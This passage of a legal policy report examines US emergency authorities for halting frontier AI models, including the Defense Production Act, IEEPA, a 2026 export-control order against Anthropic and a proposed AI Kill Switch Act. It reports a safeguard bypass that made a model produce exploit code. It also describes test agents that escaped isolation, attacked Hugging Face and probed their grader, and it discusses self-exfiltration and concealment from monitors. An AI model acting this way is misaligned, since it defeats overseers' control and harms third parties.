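The legal position depended on what the government demanded. If it wanted the same model without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that only the terms of sale had changed, and that Title I lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that an unrestricted Claude was a product it did not sell. The Commerce Department's regulations generally let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, though the department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation clause gave the government a slight advantage here.

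Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have been harder to justify, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government did have one textual argument, since the Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology. But retraining would also have raised the unsettled First Amendment question of whether a company's choices about how its model behaves are protected speech.

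The Pentagon's two threats seemed inconsistent, since it was calling Anthropic a supply chain risk while suggesting that the company's technology was so essential that the government had to compel access to it. But as Rozenshtein points out, Hegseth did not need a winning legal argument if the threat alone changed the company's behavior. On the day of the deadline, Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) still described using the Act as a threat. The Congressional Research Service's August overview of how recent administrations have used the Act mentions energy and minerals but no order against an AI company.

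The Act served both Biden's officials, who wanted to know whether models were safe, and Hegseth, who wanted safeguards removed, because it specifies so little about the purpose of an intervention. Title I is mainly a way to keep production going, like the wartime clause in nuclear law that lets the government order a reactor to operate. It would probably be easier to use for speeding up AI development than for stopping it in an emergency.

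### Renewal without a debate on AI

Congress voted on neither the 2023 reporting duty nor its revocation. The order's text became public when Biden issued it, and the Commerce Department began collecting reports under it within three months. The only formal public consultation on the duty was a month of comments on the proposed rule, which came after companies had answered the first survey. The order included no power to halt models.

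Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done at least 53 times since 1950. These renewals involve less supervision than their number suggests, because Congress often renews the Act as part of a much larger bill and sometimes misses the deadline. Most of the powers lapsed in October 2025. A law passed that November extended them to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and the annual defense bill in December moved the date to September 30 (Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026)). If Biden's reporting duty had still existed, it would have lost its legal basis for several weeks for reasons unrelated to AI. Section 708, on voluntary agreements, is one of the few provisions that do not expire.

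The latest extension runs only to December 11, 2026. It is a single sentence that replaces one date with another, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) between a clause on food aid and one on fees for regulating toxic chemicals. The funding package that contained it passed the Senate by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Because the package kept the government funded, the votes are almost no evidence of what members thought about using the Act on AI companies.

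A few members of Congress did discuss that question after the Pentagon's ultimatum. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Congress had not passed the Act to give officials "tools to extort American companies". She and Senator Andy Kim warned that using the Act this way would destroy the bipartisan support it depends on, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Republicans had earlier accused Biden of overreach for the much milder reporting duty.

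The House Financial Services Committee approved the DPA Modernization Act, a bill to rewrite the Act, by 41 to 0 on April 15, 2026, though by August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. It would extend the Act to 2031 and create a subcommittee of officials to study emerging technologies, including AI. It would also limit control of civilian distribution to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Most importantly for AI, the president could use the Title I priority powers only after a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The bill adds no such condition to the survey power, and it would raise to $100,000 the fine for refusing to answer.

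## Declared emergencies under the National Emergencies Act and IEEPA

A president can use most of the Defense Production Act without declaring a national emergency, but many other powers require a declaration. Of these, presidents most often invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets them prohibit almost any transaction in which a foreigner has an interest. IEEPA therefore gives a president broad power over foreign AI developers but little over an American company training a model in the United States.

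### From declaration to power

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president declares an emergency in a proclamation or executive order, sends it to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register. The declaration has no legal effect unless the president also names the statutes he intends to use, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). The Act does not define an emergency, and it only unlocks powers in other laws, including obscure ones such as waiving the rules on disposing of garbage at sea (The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*).

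An emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, and Congress has no vote on the renewal. In September 2026, President Trump made the 25th consecutive annual renewal of the emergency declared after the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to Zhang's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (2026). An emergency can also remain in force after the measures it was meant to support have ended. In 2014, President Obama ended the main provisions of a 2003 order protecting Iraqi assets but left the emergency in place. Trump renewed it in May 2026, according to the Brennan Center's list of declarations.

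Congress could originally end an emergency by passing a resolution in both chambers, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), and in 1985 Congress switched to a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a president can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators.

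IEEPA also requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before using the Act, explain immediately why the threat justifies the measures, and report every six months while they last. These duties need not slow an urgent order, because a president can declare the emergency and block the transactions in the same document.

### What IEEPA lets a president block

IEEPA requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, with its source wholly or substantially outside the United States. Presidents have interpreted "unusual and extraordinary" broadly. In 2025 Trump declared an emergency over trade deficits that he called "large and persistent", which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the threat be unusual. The foreign-source requirement is a more serious limit for AI, because the danger may come from an American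 company's model.

Once the president has declared the emergency, he may investigate, regulate, compel, prevent or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest". These dealings include use, transfer, import and export. He may also block property during an investigation, so officials can act before proving their suspicions. A deliberate violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, far more than the penalty for ignoring a Defense Production Act survey.

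IEEPA, as passed in 1977, barred the president from regulating personal communications that transfer nothing of value. Amendments in 1988 and 1994 extended this exemption to "information or informational materials" in any format, such as films, photographs and compact disks. The president may not regulate their import or export "directly or indirectly". The exemption is narrower for exports because it does not cover items the government already controls to prevent the spread of weapons or terrorism. It may therefore be easier to stop dangerous American model weights from leaving the country than to stop equally dangerous foreign weights from coming in.

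Congress did not have model weights in mind in 1988 or 1994, and *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* found it uncertain whether the exemption covers sending them overseas. Weights are information in the ordinary sense, and a developer can transmit them like any other file. But people cannot read them, and the same memorandum points out, in discussing the First Amendment, that they instruct a computer and communicate nothing to a person. A court that accepted this reasoning could conclude that weights resemble a machine more than a film and fall outside the exemption.

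### Cloud customers and investment in foreign AI

Presidents have used IEEPA to deal with AI at least twice, both times by stretching or creating an emergency about something broader.

In April 2015 Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks. In January 2021 Trump relied on it to order rules requiring cloud providers, which rent out computing power, to identify their foreign customers. Biden's 2023 executive order extended the plan to AI. The rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, make sure that foreign resellers did the same, and report any transaction that could let a foreigner train a powerful model useful for cyberattacks. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* notes that this caused much less controversy than the reporting duty for American developers, though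 both appeared in the same section of Biden's order. Trump revoked that order in 2025, but he renewed the cyber emergency in March 2026, so a president could revive the AI reporting plan without a new declaration.

The other use is to restrict investment. In August 2023 Biden declared an emergency over American investment in sensitive technologies in "countries of concern", meaning China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The Treasury's rules, which took effect in January 2025, forbid Americans to invest in Chinese development of AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. They also forbid investment in systems for certain military and surveillance uses, regardless of how much computation is used to train them. The general threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's reporting order. The rules do not limit what Chinese developers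 may train with money raised elsewhere.

### The TikTok rulings

The informational exemption had its most important test in 2020. On August 6, Trump ordered a ban on transactions with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok. He relied on an emergency he had declared in May 2019 over foreign technology in American communications networks. The Commerce Department then said it would bar app stores from offering TikTok or its updates, and would later bar American companies from hosting its data and carrying its traffic.

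Judge Carl Nichols, in Washington, blocked the app-store ban on September 27, hours before it was due to start. Three people who made a living from TikTok videos brought a separate case in Philadelphia, *Marland v. Trump*. Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked the remaining restrictions in that case on October 30, and Nichols blocked them too in December. The government argued that it was regulating business dealings between companies and that any effect on videos was incidental. Both judges thought this argument would probably fail, because Congress had also forbidden indirect regulation. The videos resembled the films and photographs on the statute's list, and cutting off the app would stop people from exchanging them.

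These were preliminary rulings by trial judges, and no appeals court settled the question before Biden revoked the order in June 2021. In 2024 Congress instead passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to American app stores and hosting, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. If Congress wants the president to be able to cut off a foreign AI service, it would be unwise to assume that IEEPA already allows this.

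The rulings do not protect all foreign software. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used rules based on the same 2019 emergency to ban sales of antivirus programs by Kaspersky, a Russian company. Antivirus software inspects and changes a customer's computer, and few people would describe it as a publication. The same AI model can look more like TikTok when it answers questions as a chatbot and more like Kaspersky's software when it operates a computer as an agent.

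### The 2026 tariff ruling

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not allow a president to impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts went through the nine verbs in the Act's main clause and found no mention of tariffs or duties. The government relied on the power to "regulate" imports, but it could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. No president had found a tariff power in IEEPA in its first half century, which the majority took as strong evidence that none existed.

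Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The three rejected the government's argument that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, quoting an earlier justice's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to rule against the tariffs. Because only three of the six justices who voted against the tariffs relied on the doctrine, and the principal dissent wanted an exception for foreign affairs, a company fighting an AI order could not count on the doctrine to win.

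The ruling may help the government defend an ordinary ban on a foreign AI service. "Prohibit" is one of the nine verbs, and the majority described the list as tools for sanctioning foreigners or controlling Americans "engaged in foreign commerce". The Act therefore plainly describes an order forbidding American companies to host a Chinese model, though the informational exemption might still block it. If a president instead allowed the model and taxed each subscription, the tax would conflict with the ruling.

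Using IEEPA to stop American companies from training models for American customers would be harder to defend in court. Such an order would have little to do with foreign commerce, and no president has issued a comparable one in nearly fifty years, which would count against it as it did in the tariff case. The justices did not define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports or decide whether a court may question the declaration of an emergency. Trump stopped collecting the tariffs but renewed the trade emergency a month later.

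### Three cases

Suppose a Chinese lab runs a model that can break into hospital networks and offers it to Americans through a website. The threat clearly has a foreign source, and the service clearly involves a foreign interest. The president could forbid American companies to host the service or handle its payments. The lab's best defense would be the TikTok rulings, and its case would be stronger if Americans mostly used the model to write and ask questions. The government would do well to limit its order to the hacking functions, though a developer may be unable to remove them without damaging the model's other abilities.

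If the lab had published the weights, even a lawful order would achieve little. An American who had already downloaded them would not need to deal with the lab again, although the lab's copyright arguably gives it an interest in the copy.

IEEPA works best when a foreign customer rents American computing power. If intelligence officers learned that a company abroad was using chips in Virginia to train a model for designing viruses, the president could order the cloud provider to cut the company off immediately and keep its account frozen during an investigation. The provider is renting out a service, so the informational exemption would be a weak defense. The practical problem is identifying the customer, who would probably rent through a reseller or a shell company, so the proposed identification rules matter more here than further power to prohibit. A customer who had already copied a checkpoint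 abroad could continue training on chips outside American control.

IEEPA's two main conditions would not be met if an American company, training a model in Texas with its own money and chips, discovered that the model was trying to copy itself out of the data center. A halt would be most urgent in this case, but the threat would come from inside the country and no foreigner would have an interest in the model. Officials would look for a foreign connection, and might find one in the company's shareholders or the Taiwanese factory that made its chips. However, a shareholder ordinarily owns part of a company and not its computers, and a manufacturer has no interest in chips it has already sold. If the government feared that foreign spies would steal the weights, it could more plausibly claim a foreign threat, but it would still need foreign property to act on.

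IEEPA could at least reach an American developer's business abroad. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* suggests making American developers pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions overseas, which would put pressure on any company with many foreign customers. This would still fall far short of an order to stop training. The government can also already limit foreign access through export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which require no declared emergency.

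Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which also depends on a declaration, probably does not fill the domestic gap. It lets the president close or take over certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation if he thinks national security or defense requires it. The frequency range, from 10 kilohertz to 100 gigahertz, covers most computers, but the device must also be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles", a phrase meant for radio transmitters in wartime. The memorandum reports that no president has ever used section 606(c) and that its use against AI is unlikely. After the tariff ruling, the Supreme Court seems very unlikely to read a clause about navigation as granting power over data centers.

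### Laws meant to restrain presidents

Congress passed both Acts to take back power from the president. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 had let presidents control foreign transactions in wartime, and in the 1930s Congress extended it to peacetime emergencies. Presidents then used it for unforeseen purposes. In 1968, for example, Lyndon Johnson restricted American investment abroad under an emergency that Harry Truman had declared over Korea in 1950 (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*).

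Congress examined both laws at length before passing them. A Senate committee under Frank Church and Charles Mathias spent years investigating and reported that the country had technically been in a state of emergency since March 1933. It counted at least 470 significant emergency statutes with no time limit. The House passed the National Emergencies Act by 388 to 5 in September 1975, a year before it became law. A House subcommittee then worked for more than a year on the reform that became IEEPA and produced a legislative history of almost 700 pages. Members discussed the power to block transactions as well as the rest of the package, and the House report stated that emergencies were "by their nature rare and brief". Members had no reason to discuss computing. IEEPA has no expiry date, and the president decides each year whether to renew each emergency.

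Emergencies have since been common and long. By January 2024 presidents had declared 69 that invoked IEEPA, and 39 were still in force, Casey and colleagues found. They often last nearly a decade, and the oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. From 1981 to January 2025 presidents declared about seven emergencies of all kinds per four-year term, according to The Spokesman-Review. The Brennan Center lists eleven between January 2025 and January 2026. Presidents have also kept stretching emergencies in the way Congress disliked in 1977, though less dramatically. For example, an emergency declared over hackers in 2015 became the basis for tracking AI training in 2023.

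Congress has rarely ended a declared emergency. It voted twice in 2019 to terminate Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. It ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but only because Biden signed the resolution, a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself. Casey and colleagues found no attempt before 2023 to terminate an emergency invoking IEEPA. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. House leaders had already prevented members from forcing a vote in the House by adopting a rule under which the remaining days of the session did not count as calendar days.

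Most reformers want to reverse this default. Senator Mike Lee's ARTICLE ONE Act, first introduced in 2019, would end an emergency after 30 days unless both chambers approved it, though it largely exempted emergencies that rely on IEEPA. The law professor Ilya Somin, who helped bring one of the tariff cases, returned to the subject in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) summarizes his proposals as short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer judicial review.

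A 30-day limit would suit a ban on a foreign chatbot, because the government could reimpose the ban if Congress voted late. It would be riskier for an order that kept a developer from publishing model weights. If a Senate deadlock let that order lapse for even an afternoon, the developer could publish the weights, and a later vote could not undo the release.

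## Export controls and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

The Commerce Department can impose export controls on a single company by private letter. In June 2026 it sent such a letter to Anthropic about two new models, and within hours the company had withdrawn both from all customers worldwide. The letter had in effect halted a commercial AI service under a statute written to control what foreigners can obtain. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the action as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

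### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organizations could use it for cyber defense.

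Researchers at Amazon found a way around those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the report, and an official said the administration first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

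At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed a license to send either model abroad or to transfer it to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night and left its older ones running.

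Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again to let a list of "trusted partners," American organizations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, presumably because officials could approve its users by name. Before Fable 5 could return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1.

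The Commerce Department did not publish the directive. Its wording became public because Bloomberg obtained the letter and printed it on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

### How a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export." A "foreign person" is, broadly, anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the letter covered a Korean student in Boston as well as a bank in Seoul.

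Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Even a passport check at sign-up would not have been enough, because many people use a model through someone else's software. If an insurer in Ohio had built Fable 5 into its claims system, Anthropic would have received requests from the insurer's account without knowing whether an American or a Canadian employee had made them. Some requests would have come from automated agents. The order took effect at once, so the safe way to comply was to turn the models off for everybody.

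The letter did not restrict Americans, who lost access because of this technical limit. A developer with reliable identity checks could have complied and kept serving American customers, including any criminals who had learned the bypass. As companies get better at verifying their users, a nationality rule will become less useful for halting a model.

The rule also affected Anthropic's laboratory. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that the rule could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Lutnick's second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5.

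### The legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute for controlling exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers it through the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, the bureau can use an "is informed" letter to notify a company that a particular export now needs a license. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a regulation. The bureau has sent many such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

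Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is the Act's section on emerging technologies essential to national security, which allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required". But the statutory text on GovInfo applies those controls to technology that the government has already identified through a process that includes a notice and comment period. If officials skipped that process for Fable 5, the first provision looks like a weak legal basis for the order.

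The other provision lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, among them China, Russia and Venezuela, will use the item. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for finding such a risk, but it found no precedent for using the provision to require a license for every foreigner in the world. The government could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account in London, but if that is enough to justify the requirement, the regulation's list of countries does little to limit the bureau's power.

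A more basic difficulty is that people who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, which stay on the developer's servers. The bureau said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under export control, a step that would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

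The government has two plausible answers. One is that repeated access to a model slowly transfers the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the regulations already deal with a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it.

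The other answer is that some of the model's replies are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes replies that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. The argument supports a ban on particular replies better than a ban on the whole service, since most of what foreigners ask a chatbot has nothing to do with hacking. To defend the broader ban, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the controlled replies from the rest.

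Even if a court accepted all of this, the power would have the same domestic gap as IEEPA. If a Texas developer's staff were all American, the developer would have exported nothing, even if its model tried to copy itself out of the data center. If some of the staff were foreign, a letter could stop them from working on the model, but their American colleagues could continue.

The power is better suited to open weights, at least before they are published. Weights are the clearest example of controlled technology in an AI model, and a letter might stop a developer from sending them abroad. Once many people have downloaded them, the developer could invoke an exception for widely available software.

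### Whether the order was justified

Officials gave their reasons outside the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. He compared what the bypass unlocked to a working cyber weapon. The official who spoke to Axios instead emphasized locking down the model until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks.

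Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow, that the flaws it revealed were minor and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It also argued that no developer can make a model impossible to trick, so halting models over every narrow bypass would stop all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process.

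Anthropic's later tests support the objection about narrowness. Every model it tried, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used one of those models instead. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing center agreed that Anthropic's old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

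Officials did not have those results on June 12. They knew that only safeguards kept the public from using an exceptionally capable hacking tool, and that someone had bypassed them within three days. They could not yet tell whether the method would work on more dangerous requests. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls a sweeping suspension the "conservative move" because the government can judge the technical merits afterwards. Unlike a successful attack on a hospital or power company, a suspension could be reversed if the fear proved groundless.

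The halt also hurt security, because defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws. More than a hundred cyber and technology executives asked the administration to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. On the public evidence, a pause of a few days is easier to defend than one of nearly three weeks, because testing the same tasks on competing models would have shown fairly quickly how much the bypass added beyond what those models could already do.

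Many observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February and March it had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and designated it a supply chain risk, after the dispute over military uses of Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record justifying those measures "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June directive as proof that he had been right about the company. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

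A less sinister explanation is that the government believed Anthropic, which had itself advertised how dangerous the underlying model was. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus remarked that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product as a munition. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, also quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The administration's request to OpenAI two weeks later makes pure hostility somewhat less likely, though a request is milder than the order Anthropic received.

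### Executive Order 14409 and control by request

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order that favored cooperation with AI companies. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

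The disclaimer in Section 3(c) of the order only prevents anyone from using that section to create mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. The order therefore neither authorized nor prohibited Lutnick's June directive. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary system may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

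The administration's dealings with OpenAI show how it can restrict a release without a formal order. On June 26, the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI limited the release at the government's request and under protest, then released the model more widely in July. Perez traces the arrangement to voluntary testing agreements that began in August 2024.

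A request of this kind has a practical advantage over the June directive because it comes before customers have built their work around the model. But it gives customers no order to read or challenge, and the government does not have to state what danger it has found. OpenAI had reason to doubt that it could safely refuse, because Anthropic, its main competitor, had just lost both of its newest models in one evening. The agreement was legally voluntary, but the threat of a similar directive probably helped to secure it.

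As the government reopened access, it also obtained promises from Anthropic to expand testing before release, report serious bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments may all be sensible, and some continued earlier cooperation. But Anthropic made them while negotiating for the return of its main products, and no statute defines what an agency may ask for in such negotiations.

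In September, Dario Amodei proposed that developers let outside evaluators into their companies and coordinate checks as their models become more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. That made a voluntary accord among the leading companies easier to imagine, but Perez observes that such proposals concern the pace of development and do not settle who may stop a system already in use. If one signatory abandoned the accord during a dangerous release, the others could do little but object.

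### The missing parts of the power

Measured against the seven parts of an emergency power, the June directive was clear about who decided and whom it covered. The Commerce Secretary signed it, and it named one company and two models. But the Act has no category for frontier models and no compute threshold, so other developers could not tell whether a later order might cover their own models.

The trigger was much less clear. The regulation requires an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, but Lutnick identified no such use. The FAA also faced a low threshold when it grounded the 737 MAX, but it published the evidence that had led it to change its position. Anthropic had to infer the reason for the directive from conversations with officials.

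The department could require a license, but it had no tailored way to shut down a service, such as ordering that hospitals stay connected while they switched to another model. The FAA had let planes in the air finish their flights, but Anthropic's customers got no time to switch, including some who were using the model to protect computer networks.

Court review was limited. The clause reproduced in Civic Source's *50 U.S.C. § 4821* exempts the Act's functions, with narrow exceptions, from the main provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, including those that companies ordinarily use to ask a court to set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary. A challenger can still try to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but a complaint that officials misjudged the evidence would face a serious obstacle.

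Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the directive went beyond the statute and restricted informational materials. The government lifted the controls a week later. A short halt can easily end before a judge rules on it, even when thousands of businesses lose service.

The directive also had no end date and no published conditions for resuming service. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick which criteria he would use to lift it and who would decide. Their letter, the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), included twelve questions and requested answers by June 26. Negotiators improvised the restart, restoring service first to named users and then, after Anthropic had repaired the safeguard, to everyone. Perez thinks existing laws on stopping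 AI almost entirely neglect this kind of staged return, with evidence required along the way. The staged return worked reasonably well here because the company and the government both wanted a quick settlement.

### The debate record

Congress enacted the Export Control Reform Act as part of a defense authorization bill that became law in August 2018, according to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*. The final votes were on the whole bill, so, like the votes on the FAA's emergency clause, they don't show how much support the Act itself had. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that the Act, unlike earlier export control statutes, has no expiry date. Congress therefore doesn't have to vote again to keep the power in force.

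The 2018 Act provided for public discussion of new technologies before the government controlled them. Akin Gump expected a short consultation and advised companies to start preparing comments immediately. In 2026, the government held no public consultation on Fable 5 or Mythos 5 before Anthropic learned of the controls on a Friday evening. Congress did not vote on the directive, and the four House members wrote their questions six days after it took effect.

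The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed five months before the directive, is the best evidence of what legislators thought about remote access. It would have let the bureau control foreigners' remote use of technology already subject to export rules. The Commerce Department acted as though it had that power while the bill was still pending in the Senate.

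## Orders to shut a model down after an incident

Six weeks after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a powerful AI system after a serious incident. Perez describes it as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

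The press release announcing the bill, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presented it as a response to the Anthropic order, for which the government had "awkwardly" borrowed an export law, and to the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. As drafted, the bill might not have applied to either event.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents with reduced safeguards to test how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they found a way to communicate through a shared store of software components, which they were only supposed to read, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They then reached the open internet, where 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion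 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents.

Accounts of why the agents did this changed over the summer. In mid-August, Lieu wrote in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (Lieu, 2026) that the model had gone looking for the answer key to its test. On August 26, investigators from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the program that graded them worked. One of the bill's triggers depends on which goal a system was pursuing, and a reasonably good answer came more than a month after OpenAI's disclosure. A Secretary deciding on an emergency order before then would have had to guess the agents' goal.

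### Which companies the bill covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. As those prices drop, developers could train more capable models without coming under the law. For example, the training run of 6 × 10^25 operations described earlier would keep 20,000 chips busy for 87 days, or about 42 million chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, this computing is worth about $125 million, which is above the threshold, but at $2 it is worth about $83 million, which is below it.

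The company must also offer the system to outsiders through a hosted service or a programming interface, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The company need not have trained the model itself, so a software company that built a popular product on another developer's model could qualify. The bill exempts companies that operate or supply a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

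Lieu said in August that the bill, as written, would not affect open-weight models, according to CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). He called them a difficult problem because people can change a downloaded model however they like.

Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules within 90 days. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version, which would have helped Anthropic's customers in June. It would have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure as well.

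### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds and excludes anything that happens during red-teaming or other structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
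- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

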